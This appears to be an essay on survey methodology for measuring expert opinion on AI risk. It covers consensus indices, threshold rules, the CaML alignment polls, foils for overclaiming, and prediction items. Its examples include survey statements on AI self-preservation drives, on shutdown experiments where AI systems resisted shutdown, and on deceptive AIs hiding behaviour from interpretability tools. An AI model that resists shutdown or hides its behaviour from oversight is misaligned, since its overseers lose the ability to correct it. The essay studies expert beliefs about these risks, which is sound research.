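| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Consensus index | Van der Eijk's A | Distance from an even spread (calculated) |
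|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Scattered | 3 | 1.41 | 0.43 | 0 | 0% |
| Polarised | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 61% |

The polarised group scores 61 percent because this metric, like entropy, doesn't depend on the order of the steps. It measures how concentrated the answers are, and answers split between the two extremes are more concentrated than answers spread over all five steps. The metric could be useful for unordered options, but calling its result consensus on a Likert scale would be misleading.

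There is no standard measure. agrmt, a package for the statistical program R, includes measures by at least six sets of authors besides van der Eijk. Its documentation also warns that A needs at least three steps and does not show which answer is most common. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) adds another measure and compares it with five alternatives on all of the about 4.6 million possible distributions of 100 answers over five steps. One of the five is a formula that researchers fitted to experts' ratings of how polarised various distributions were, so it is deliberately based on their judgement.

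Combining direction and spread in one number hides even more. Tastle and Tastle propose a "strength of consensus" score, which measures how close the answers are to "strongly agree". In their invented example, two student teams give 16 answers each. One team has no "strongly agree" answers and two "strongly disagree", the other has two "strongly agree" and four "strongly disagree", and both score 54 percent. The score would also barely separate the unanimous, scattered and polarised groups, which would get 58, 54 and 50 percent.

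A sensible report on a survey of AI researchers gives the percentage of answers at each step of the scale, so readers can calculate any measure of agreement they like. A single index is still useful for sorting dozens of items, if the organisers say which index they used and which way the answers lean.

### Threshold rules

Some organisers prefer a yes-or-no result, so they set a threshold, such as Vickers's 95 percent standard, that the answers must meet to count as consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also used a threshold. It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. When the experts rated who was vulnerable to AI risks and who was responsible for addressing them, consensus required at least 90 percent of the answers to be within one point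 of the median and over 60 percent to be on the median itself.

The table applies this rule to two invented groups of 100 people. The first is the group from the example of van der Eijk's layers. The second is the same, except that one person has moved from step 4 to step 3.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Within one point of the median | On the median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
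| First | 2 | 6 | 20 | 61 | 11 | 92% | 61% | Consensus |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 21 | 60 | 11 | 92% | 60% | No consensus |

One person's change of mind turns consensus into no consensus, although the Tastle–Wierman index falls only from 0.738 to 0.734.

Saeri and colleagues say they chose a two-part rule because they thought it too strict to expect 90 percent of experts to choose the same step, but too lax to declare consensus when experts are evenly split over three steps. The second worry is justified, because if 33 people disagreed, 34 were neutral and 33 agreed, all 100 would be within one point of the median. The requirement about the median itself rules this case out.

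That reasoning supports a second requirement but does not justify setting it at 60 percent. The study states the rule in three ways. The methods section requires over 60 percent on the median, a supplement requires over 50 percent, and several chart captions mention only the requirement that 90 percent be within one point. Under either of the last two versions, the second group in the table also reaches consensus. The study's data are public, so readers can recount the results under each version.

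The rule also works differently at the ends of the scale than in the middle. If the median is 5, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the group has already met most of the second requirement. But only answers of 4 and 5 are within one point of that median, whereas a median of 3 allows answers of 2, 3 and 4. A higher rate of consensus at one part of the scale may therefore be partly due to the rule.

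Threshold rules also usually fail to account for chance. Saeri and colleagues call their 90 percent threshold conservative, and it is demanding, but a small group can still meet it by luck. The smallest group for any risk in the Delphi study had 34 experts. If they were a random sample from a large field in which 88 percent of people were within one point of the median, the sample would have about a 40 percent chance of meeting the threshold, even though the field as a whole would not meet it.

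Thresholds for consensus are conventions, like pass marks in an exam. Organisers need to choose them before seeing the answers, because otherwise they can pick whichever threshold produces the headline they want.

### The CaML alignment polls of summer 2026

CaML's polls show what we can learn about a small panel from its lean and standard deviation. In summer 2026, CaML asked 14 named researchers to respond privately to 14 statements on an 11-point scale. They included the blogger Scott Alexander, Jeff Sebo of New York University, and employees of Amazon and NVIDIA. CaML then polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, on the same statements and one more. The 15 forum polls received 1,444 votes, or about 96 each, and over 100 comments.

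CaML scored each statement by its lean, which is the mean answer on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), and by the standard deviation of the answers. Two statements concerned s-risks (suffering risks), which are risks that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale. One compared work on s-risks with work on x-risks (existential risks). In that statement, "at the margin" refers to the value of a little extra work, not of the whole field.

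The table gives the results that CaML discusses in its text. A dash marks a figure that CaML leaves to its charts.

| Statement (shortened) | Forum lean | Panel lean | Standard deviation | Share of forum voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the margin, s-risk work in AI is more important than x-risk work | −1.2 | +1.2 | Panel 3.2 | – |
| S-risk research is on track | −2.0 | Disagree | – | 3 of 73 |
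| Compassion should be one of the traits that alignment promotes | +2.4 | Not asked | Forum 1.9 | 89% |
| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | – | – | Forum 3.1 | – |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools | – | +0.4 | Panel 2.6 | 84% |

The interpretability tools in the last statement are methods for working out what a model is doing from its internal workings.

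The panel's answers varied more on the first statement than on any other. They were about as scattered as if people had chosen all 11 steps of the scale equally often, which would give a standard deviation of 3.16, so CaML's description of the panel as "somewhat split" is too mild. Forum voters' answers were almost as scattered on whether the field neglects non-human suffering. CaML suggests that some voters compared the attention this suffering gets with the moral stakes, while others compared it with common-sense views. If so, they disagreed partly about what "neglected" means.

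With answers this scattered, a mean of +1.2 from 14 people is very uncertain. Its standard error is 3.2 ÷ √14, or 0.86. For a sample of 14, a 95 percent interval extends 2.16 standard errors, or about 1.85 points, either side of the mean, from about −0.6 to +3.0. Even if the panel were a random sample of alignment researchers, the field could lean slightly against the statement or clearly in favour of it. The same calculation for the panel's +0.4 on deceptive AIs gives an interval from about −1.1 to +1.9.

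There is better evidence that the panel and the forum differ. Their leans on s-risk work are 2.4 points apart, and no forum poll had a standard deviation above 3.1. If 73 people voted on this statement, as they did on whether s-risk research is on track, the gap is at least 2.6 times its standard error. However, CaML picked it out as the largest of 14 gaps between the two groups, so its size is probably partly due to luck. The questions also differed slightly, because CaML added clarifications to the forum polls after hearing from the panel.

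The panel was not a random sample. Howie Lempel, a forum commenter, estimated that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, that another focused on astronomical suffering, and that at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. He doubted that anyone would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects. If those seven averaged +3.5 on the s-risk statement (an invented figure), the other seven must have averaged −1.1, almost the same as the forum. CaML's choice of whom to invite could therefore explain the panel's entire lean.

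The organisers agreed that the criticism was fair but believed it was helpful to include people who had thought deeply about the subject. Their report on the forum now says near the top that most of the panel is focused on s-risks. The copy on LessWrong, another discussion website, lists the same 14 names without that remark.

CaML describes the polls as an initial probe meant to start discussion, not an exhaustive account of the community's position. It also notes that only people using the Effective Altruism Forum could vote, although CaML advertised the polls elsewhere too, and that respondents interpreted terms such as "suffering", "consciousness" and "post-AGI" differently. The organisers also could not separate neutral respondents from unsure ones.

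CaML told forum voters to treat their percentage of agreement as their credence in the statement. If they did, a lean of −1.2 corresponds to an average credence of 38 percent. "The community disagrees" would then be a strong way to say that members, on average, think the statement is somewhat more likely to be false than true.

The polls are good evidence that these forum voters were dissatisfied with progress on s-risks, because only three of 73 took the opposite view. They are weak evidence about what alignment researchers in general think of s-risk work.

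### Turning scores into labels

Readers who want to know which questions are closed will look for a label rather than a table of distributions. The following rule for assigning labels is invented for illustration. Organisers check the labels from top to bottom and use the first one that fits. Percentages are shares of everyone who answered the item, including those who chose "don't know" or "ill-formed".

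| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unformed | Fewer than 50 percent take a side by agreeing or disagreeing |
| Settled | At least 90 percent are on the same side, most rate the published evidence as moderate or better, and the median chance that respondents give of a large change in their own answer is at most 10 percent |
| Leaning | At least 60 percent are on one side and at most 20 percent are on the other |
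| Divided | Everything else |

The label "settled" requires ratings of evidence and expected change, which the four-part item can provide. A survey that asked only about agreement therefore cannot show that a statement is settled, however many people agree. For example, CaML's poll on compassion found 89 percent in favour, which counts as leaning, and even 90 percent would not have counted as settled.

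The scattered and polarised groups both count as divided. The unanimous group counts as unformed, even though its consensus index is 1, because everyone in it answered "neutral".

Field's results show how much the choice of cut-offs matters. He counts the self-preservation statement as a point of consensus but also lists it among the subjects that divide opinion. Both descriptions are defensible because he sets no cut-off for either. Under the rule above, opinion on the statement is divided, because 51 percent agreement is below the 60 percent cut-off.

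Other cut-offs give other labels. The full distribution of answers might too, but Field does not publish it. His summary figures imply that between about 11 and 27 percent disagreed. The two invented distributions below both match his 51 percent agreement, mean of 3.39 and standard deviation of 1.03.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Disagree | Consensus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
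| Few opponents | 9% | 4% | 36% | 41% | 10% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Many opponents | 1% | 24% | 24% | 37% | 14% | 25% | 0.61 |

The consensus index barely separates them, although one has almost twice as many people who disagree. Small changes to the rule do separate them.

| Cut-offs | Few opponents | Many opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The rule as stated | Divided | Divided |
| Leaning requires 50 percent on one side instead of 60 | Leaning | Divided |
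| Leaning requires 50 percent on one side and allows 30 percent on the other | Leaning | Leaning |
| Unformed applies when fewer than 70 percent take a side | Unformed | Divided |

All of these cut-offs are reasonable, and depending on which one is used, the statement can get any label except "settled". The statement also fails the Delphi study's rule under any distribution consistent with Field's figures, because at most about 42 percent of the answers can be at the median.

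Chance adds to the uncertainty. If all 111 respondents rated the statement and were a random sample, the 95 percent interval for agreement would run from about 42 to 60 percent, so the true share could be above or below a 50 percent cut-off. When an item's interval spans two labels, organisers should report both, such as "divided or leaning", and publish the share of answers at each step so that readers can apply other cut-offs.

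## Asking experts where their beliefs come from and testing what they say

Two surveys could each find that 51 percent of researchers expect self-preservation drives to emerge, even if most respondents in one had run shutdown tests and most in the other had read the same essay. Organisers can distinguish these cases by including a source item, which asks respondents what their belief is based on. But people often don't know what their beliefs are based on, so organisers also need ways to check the answers.

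### Reasons and causes

The reasons a person offers in support of a belief may differ from its causes, which are the things without which she would not hold the belief, or would hold it less firmly. Suppose a researcher named Nora says she expects self-preservation drives because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. That may be a good reason, but perhaps she came to expect the drives because her supervisor did, and learned the argument a year later. In that case she would hold the belief even if she had never learned the argument, but might not hold it if she had worked under a different supervisor.

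Anyone who wants to know whether the claim is true should examine Nora's reason for believing it, wherever she got that reason. But she and her colleagues may all have copied the same supervisor, so judging how much her agreement adds to theirs requires knowing what caused her belief.

Gates's 2022 interviews, from which Field took his statements, record many of the reasons researchers gave for their views. Gates asked 97 researchers about the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. At some point in the conversation, 55 called it valid and 51 called it invalid. The most common objections were that developers would not design a system's objective that way, and that humans or other AI systems would oversee it. Only 91 people gave any response, so at least 15 called the argument both valid and invalid. These counts are approximate, because one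 person sorted most of the answers and nobody checked all of the sorting. Still, some researchers seem to have been working out their reasons as they spoke, and their answer to a source item could have depended on when Gates asked it.

Experts may also misremember what they used to believe. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) cites studies that followed the same people over time and found that they tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. A researcher who used to be sceptical may therefore believe she was always worried, and see no change to explain. People also report changes that never happened.

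Experts' reports of what they have done or read are more trustworthy than their reports of how it affected their opinions. Nora probably remembers whether she has run a shutdown test or read a certain paper, and other people can often check. It is much harder for her to say how the paper affected her opinion, because she can't observe what she would think now if she hadn't read it.

### Why "did this change your mind?" misleads

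In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". Graham and Coppock think these voters mostly meant that they supported him anyway. They call this response substitution, answering a different question from the one asked.

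Let Y(1) be a person's attitude when she knows a piece of information, and Y(0) the attitude she would have without it. The effect of the information is Y(1) − Y(0). A question about change is meant to measure the sign of this difference, but many people answer with Y(1) instead.

Graham and Coppock tested this with information about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota who was little known outside his district. One group read that a colleague had accused him of sexual harassment, then said whether this made them more or less likely to support him. In a separate group, a random half read the accusation, and then everyone rated their support on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two halves' ratings gives an unbiased estimate of the accusation's effect.

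The separate group also answered a counterfactual question. Members who had read the accusation imagined how they would have answered without knowing about it, while the others read it and answered again.

| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change question: share saying "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
| Counterfactual question: average effect in scale points | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Experiment: average effect in scale points | 0.02 | −2.01 |

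In the experiment, the accusation reduced support for Cornish only among Republicans, since few Democrats would have voted for him anyway. Answers to the change question suggested that he lost support mainly among Democrats. Answers to the counterfactual question correctly showed a larger effect among Republicans, but they overstated the effect on Democrats and understated the effect on Republicans.

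Graham and Coppock tried the two formats on ten pieces of information and reported results separately for each party, giving 20 cases. The change question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 cases, and the counterfactual question in 3. The published article states that the counterfactual question's three errors all involved estimates too small to distinguish from zero, but *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects this to two. The exception is the −0.49 for Democrats in the table. The counterfactual estimate also differed significantly from the experiment in 6 cases, so the counterfactual question is better than the change question but can't replace an experiment.

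Gates's follow-up has the same weakness as the Alabama poll. When Gates contacted researchers again five to six months after their interviews, 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some may have meant only that they now took the subject seriously. The 15 percent who reported new actions at work gave more useful answers, because an action is easier to remember and verify than a change in belief.

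A survey about self-preservation drives should therefore ask for the respondent's credence that these drives will emerge, and then ask, "Suppose you had never learned of any experiment in which an AI system resisted shutdown. What probability would you have given?" This is better than asking, "Have shutdown experiments made you more confident that these drives will emerge?" A respondent who answers 70 percent and then 60 believes that the experiments raised her credence by 10 percentage points. She could be wrong, and organisers cannot easily check her answer against a comparison group of specialists who don't know about the experiments, because most already do.

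Organisers who must keep a question about belief change can at least ask for the credence first. Using the equivalent order in Graham and Coppock's studies reduced the share of people who reported any change by 10 percentage points.

### What Field asked about familiarity

Field asked his respondents how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and compared the answers with their beliefs. The options were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". He did not ask respondents where their beliefs came from.

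| Safety term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little (calculated) | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

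Of the experts surveyed, 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21 percent had heard of it. The table implies that at least 37 percent had, and the true figure is higher if any of the other 63 percent had heard the name. The paper makes the same mistake about coherent extrapolated volition, giving 8 percent when at least 23 percent had heard of it.

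Many respondents also did not know established terms from their own field. Forty-three percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, and 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, although Field took both terms from university machine learning courses. Safety terms were less familiar overall, but AI researchers are specialists, and none of them knows all of the field's vocabulary.

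People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Thirty of Gates's interviewees had not heard of AI alignment but called the argument for it valid once Gates explained it. Some may have agreed out of politeness, since Gates was interested in the subject. Their answers still show that unfamiliarity with a term is a poor measure of whether someone would reject the idea.

### Two clusters of belief

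Field concludes that experts hold one of two world views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect self-preservation drives and to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These beliefs also vary with when respondents want AGI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built.

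His evidence is a diagram of correlations between five statements, which he chose because they were the most strongly correlated in his data. The correlations shown are at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, so knowing someone's view on off switches does little to predict her view on drives.

Correlations show which statements go together, but not whether people fall into two groups. The same correlations would appear if researchers ranged continuously from unworried to very worried, with most near the middle. To find two groups, Field would need to add up each person's answers and check whether the totals have two peaks. At least a fifth of the people he surveyed probably agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, which means many respondents don't fit neatly into either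 view.

Beliefs that go together do not necessarily change together, either. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments with members of the public and political elites and found that a change in one attitude need not change related ones. Similarly, an engineer who learns that an off switch can fail may still think that AI will have no drives.

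### Why familiarity and concern might go together

The better Field's respondents knew instrumental convergence, the less likely they were to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.40. Field attributes some scepticism to unfamiliarity, but at least four explanations fit the data:

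- People who learn the arguments become more worried.
- People who are already worried seek out the arguments.
- Something else, such as joining a safety programme, makes people both familiar with the terms and worried.
- Worried people exaggerate how much they know.

The safety programme could produce most of the correlation by itself. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of the sample, and their mean for "overstated" was about 1.8 points below that of academics and industry researchers. Suppose that they rated their familiarity 2 points higher than everyone else did, and that familiarity ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 (both figures are invented). Suppose also that familiarity and concern were completely unrelated among safety researchers and among everyone else. The published standard deviation for "overstated" is 1.19, so the correlation in the whole sample would be

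−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.8 × 2) ÷ (1.19 × 1.3) = −0.19.

That is most of the −0.23 correlation Field found, although no academic's opinion in this example depends on what she has read. Field could test this explanation by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

### Catching people who overclaim

Survey organisers can use foils to check whether people exaggerate their knowledge. A foil is a made-up term that sounds real, such as "lateral goal anchoring" (invented here). Organisers mix foils with real terms and ask respondents how much they know about each. A respondent's hit rate is the share of real terms she claims to know at least a little about, and her false-alarm rate is the same share for foils.

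Suppose two respondents see four real terms and four made-up ones, called foils. Each claims to know three of the real terms, a hit rate of 75 percent. One also claims to know one foil, a false-alarm rate of 25 percent, while the other claims to know three, a rate of 75 percent. They would look equally knowledgeable without the foils, which let the organisers see that the second person's answers don't distinguish real terms from made-up ones.

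The same idea can correct a percentage for a whole group. Let h be the share who claim to know a real term, f the share who claim to know a foil, and k the share who really know the term. If people who don't know the real term claim it as often as people claim a foil, then h = k + (1 − k)f, which gives

k = (h − f) ÷ (1 − f).

Thirty-seven percent of Field's respondents claimed to know at least a little about instrumental convergence. If a hypothetical 10 percent had claimed the same about a foil, the corrected share would be (0.37 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 30 percent.

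Overclaiming can also create a correlation where none exists. Suppose that 30 percent of both worried and unworried researchers know a term, but that among those who don't, 20 percent of the worried and 5 percent of the unworried claim to. In the survey, 44 percent of worried researchers would then appear to know the term, compared with 34 percent of the rest. Organisers should therefore calculate false-alarm rates separately for each group they intend to compare.

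Foils need testing, because some honest people will mistake a foil for a real term that it closely resembles. Organisers should first search for each foil to make sure that nobody uses it, and afterwards tell respondents which terms were made up.

### Asking the same people again

Foils show whether people know what they claim to know, but not whether their accounts of their beliefs are stable. Organisers can check stability by giving the same people the same source item again a few weeks later.

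Suppose 100 people choose the main source of a belief from a list, and 60 choose the same source when asked again. Some would match by chance, particularly if one option is popular. If chance alone would produce 30 matches, there were 30 more matches than expected out of a possible 70, or 43 percent. The answers would be too unstable for judgements about individuals, although the group percentages might barely change.

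Asking repeatedly can expose an unreliable account, but it can't confirm that a consistent one is true. Nora might say every month that the argument about goals persuaded her, even if it didn't, because she has told that story so often that she remembers it better than the events.

### Readings, talks and random assignment

Only an experiment can show directly that a source changes beliefs. Field ran one within his survey. After the respondents had rated the nine statements, software randomly gave each of them one of four short readings:

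- an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the case for worrying about alignment
- Bill Joy's warning about technological risks, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which focuses on technologies other than AI
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the baseline

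Respondents then rated the statements again. They were slightly more worried on average, but it is unclear whether the readings caused this. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible of the four, though it may not have persuaded them.

Field takes the small changes as support for researchers having robust world views, but the experiment was too small for that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading into the final third of the survey, or about 22 per reading. If each person's answers before and after the reading had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the published standard deviation for "overstated", the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 of a step on the five-point scale between the effects of two readings. Few five-minute readings change expert opinion that much. With 200 people per reading, the experiment could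 detect a difference of about 0.2.

If sceptics were more likely to leave early when they got Aschenbrenner's scenario than when they got the WIRED article, the people who remained in the two groups would no longer be comparable. Organisers should therefore report how many people left after each reading.

Surveying people before and after an event gives weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it does not rely on their memory of what they used to think. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers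 that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
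|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The other attendee had heard nothing about the arguments. Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can change how people see the risk, particularly if they are new to the subject.

The event probably changed some answers, since an hour is too short for much else to have happened. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, as the paper acknowledges. The survey also can't show whether the new opinions lasted until the next day.

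The relationship with familiarity is less certain than it looks in the table, because attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone Soares had just persuaded might have felt that she knew little before, while someone who heard nothing new might have rated her earlier knowledge highly. Asking about familiarity at the start would have avoided this.

The Harvard results also complicate Field's explanation of scepticism. Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with attendees' estimates of the risk. Afterwards, attendees with more familiarity gave lower estimates, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey. Both samples were self-selected, and people who choose to attend a talk with that title may be worried whether or not they know the arguments. The relationship between familiarity and concern therefore seems to depend on who is in the sample.

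If more people apply to attend a future event than the room can hold, the organisers could allocate seats by lottery and survey all the applicants a month after the event. A difference in answers between those who got a seat and those who didn't would show the event's lasting effect, provided that most people in both groups responded.

### Comparing answers with written reasoning

Experiments can measure how a new source affects people's opinions now, but not how a researcher formed her opinion ten years ago. To check her account of that, organisers can compare her answer to the survey question about where her belief came from with what she wrote or said at the time.

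In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did part of this on a large scale by using three language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. The models found 1,943 conclusions and sorted the premises behind them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

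The team then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the underlying points where their arguments conflicted. In the debate about existential risk, about 40 percent of these points were causal claims, 26 percent were forecasts, and only 11 percent were values. One optimistic argument was that people, not evolution, design AI, so AI will lack the drives that would lead it to harm us. A common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. A source item about self-preservation drives should therefore let respondents say whether they rely on a comparison with evolution, a theory of goals, or tests of actual systems.

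Suppose a researcher says that her opinion rests on shutdown experiments, but everything she wrote before the survey relies on the comparison with evolution. Her answer then deserves some doubt, though she may have changed her mind since, or may have written what she thought would persuade her readers. Even if her answer matched her writing, it could still be wrong. Koçak and colleagues state that they analyse only expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. Published arguments are also often incomplete. For 76 percent of the podcast conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left unstated.

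The comparison works best if the person who reads the old texts doesn't know how their author answered the survey. Otherwise the reader can easily find in them whatever reason the author later gave. The comparison also requires respondents to give up their anonymity, which many will refuse to do.

### How much 100 experts with shared sources know

These checks are useful even in a large survey, because adding more people helps much less if they share sources. Errors from a common source do not cancel out in the average.

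Suppose that each of n experts estimates some quantity, and that their errors average zero in the long run and have the same variance, σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n.

If the experts were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ² ÷ n. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise:

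effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When experts' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, surveying 900 more experts adds less information than one independent expert would, because the effective number of independent experts cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10. A correlation this small is easy to overlook, and it could arise if a tenth of the variance in each expert's error came from something they had all read and the rest was specific to that expert.

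Finding people with different sources helps more. If 50 of the 100 experts came from one research tradition and 50 from another, with a correlation of 0.1 within each tradition and none between them, the effective number would rise from 9 to 17.

When experts share a source, their individual estimates can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose 100 experts whose errors are independent all read the same report, which halves the variance of each person's error but gives their errors a correlation of 0.1. A reader who consults one expert benefits from the report, but a reader who relies on the average is worse off because its variance is now more than five times what it was.

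Organisers cannot calculate ρ from how closely the experts agree, since the experts may agree because they are all correct. They could estimate it from questions whose answers later become known, but errors on those questions may not resemble errors about systems that don't exist yet. For conditional claims about future AI, asking experts where their beliefs come from provides one of the few available clues to whether ρ is large.

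### A source item worth using

A useful survey item about the sources of a belief mostly covers things that respondents can remember and others can check. The following item, which nobody has validated, comes right after respondents give their credence in the conditional version of the self-preservation statement.

1. In one or two sentences, what is your main reason for this answer?
2. Which of these had you done before today? (Run or reproduced a shutdown test; read a full report of one; read a theoretical argument about AI goals; discussed the question with colleagues; followed it in the news; none of these)
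3. Which work or person has influenced your answer most? Give a title or name, or write "don't know".
4. Suppose you had never come across that work or person. What probability would you have given?

The open question comes first so that the list doesn't suggest reasons to people. Organisers can add a short list of titles to part 2, including a made-up one as a foil. Part 4, the counterfactual question, is the least reliable, so organisers should report its results as what respondents believe about their own minds.

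Suppose 100 researchers answer, and 60 of them name the same essay in part 3. Those 60 have an average credence of 65 percent, and their average estimate of what it would have been without the essay is 58 percent. The organisers can conclude that these 60 people know the essay and believe it raised their credence by an average of 7 points, but not that it actually did so or that sceptics would change their minds if they read it.

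The organisers should also stop treating the 100 answers as independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the 60 people's errors had a correlation of 0.2 with one another and everyone else's were independent. A simple average would then be about as precise as one from 12 independent experts, and giving each of the 60 less weight could raise that to as many as 45. The organisers should read the essay before reducing those weights, because if it reports a careful experiment that the other 40 have never seen, the 60 may be the people most worth listening to.

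## Asking experts to predict each other's answers

Researchers learn what their colleagues think from papers, talks and online arguments, and can easily get the wrong impression. A prediction item asks respondents how other respondents will answer, so organisers can compare those predictions with the survey's results.

Suppose that 51 percent of researchers agree that self-preservation drives will emerge, as in Field's survey, but that on average they expect only 20 percent to agree. Those who agree would think they were in a small minority, and some might avoid the subject. If they expected 85 percent to agree, they might write papers that take the drives for granted, even though about half of their readers don't accept that premise. The level of agreement is the same in both cases, so only a prediction item can distinguish them. A prediction item also gives more detail than asking whether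 the field treats a question as closed, because the answer is a number that organisers can check as soon as the survey ends.

### What language researchers got wrong about each other

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, their NLP Community Metasurvey asked respondents whether they agreed with 32 statements. At the end of each section, they also asked respondents to estimate what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree with each statement in it. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 0–20 or 20–40 percent, and the team treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

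| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of other fields' insights | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

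Respondents were most wrong about scaling. They thought the field was evenly split on whether more data and computing power would be enough, but fewer than one in five believed it. They also greatly underestimated support for work with other fields, which was in the 80–100 percent range. Only 11 percent of them chose that range.

The predictions concerned all active NLP researchers, but only about 5 percent of them answered the survey. The predictions could have been accurate for the field even though they didn't match the sample. But this would explain the whole error on scaling only if researchers who disagreed with the statement were more than four times as likely to respond as those who agreed. The same calculation for the question about work with other fields also gives a ratio of about four. Respondents were disproportionately American, and many had found the survey through Twitter,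 but a bias that large is hard to believe.

Michael and colleagues suggest that social media may amplify controversy, or that people who don't know the answer may guess near 50 percent. The second explanation deserves serious consideration. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, and even the most accurate group, the "slightly confident", was off by 18.5. Choosing the middle range every time would have given an average error of only about 16 points, according to a calculation from the published results that assumes the team measured errors from the midpoints of the ranges.

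An accurate average can therefore be misleading. The team concludes that NLP researchers know they disagree about whether models can understand language, because respondents predicted on average that 49 percent would agree and 51 percent did. But people guessing would have produced the same average. The average prediction was also accurate on whether governments should regulate NLP, yet 31 percent of respondents expected agreement to be below 20 percent when it was 41 percent. Organisers should publish the full distribution of predictions as well as the average.

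### Predictions by safety researchers

People who work on AI safety form a smaller community, so they might know each other's opinions better. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to the future permanently losing much of its value because researchers did not solve some technical safety problem. The organisations were OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

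Bensinger's 2021 survey asked a similar question. According to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents, or 58 percent, gave a probability above 10 percent. He thinks the field had partly changed since 2017, but says the result also casts doubt on his original claim.

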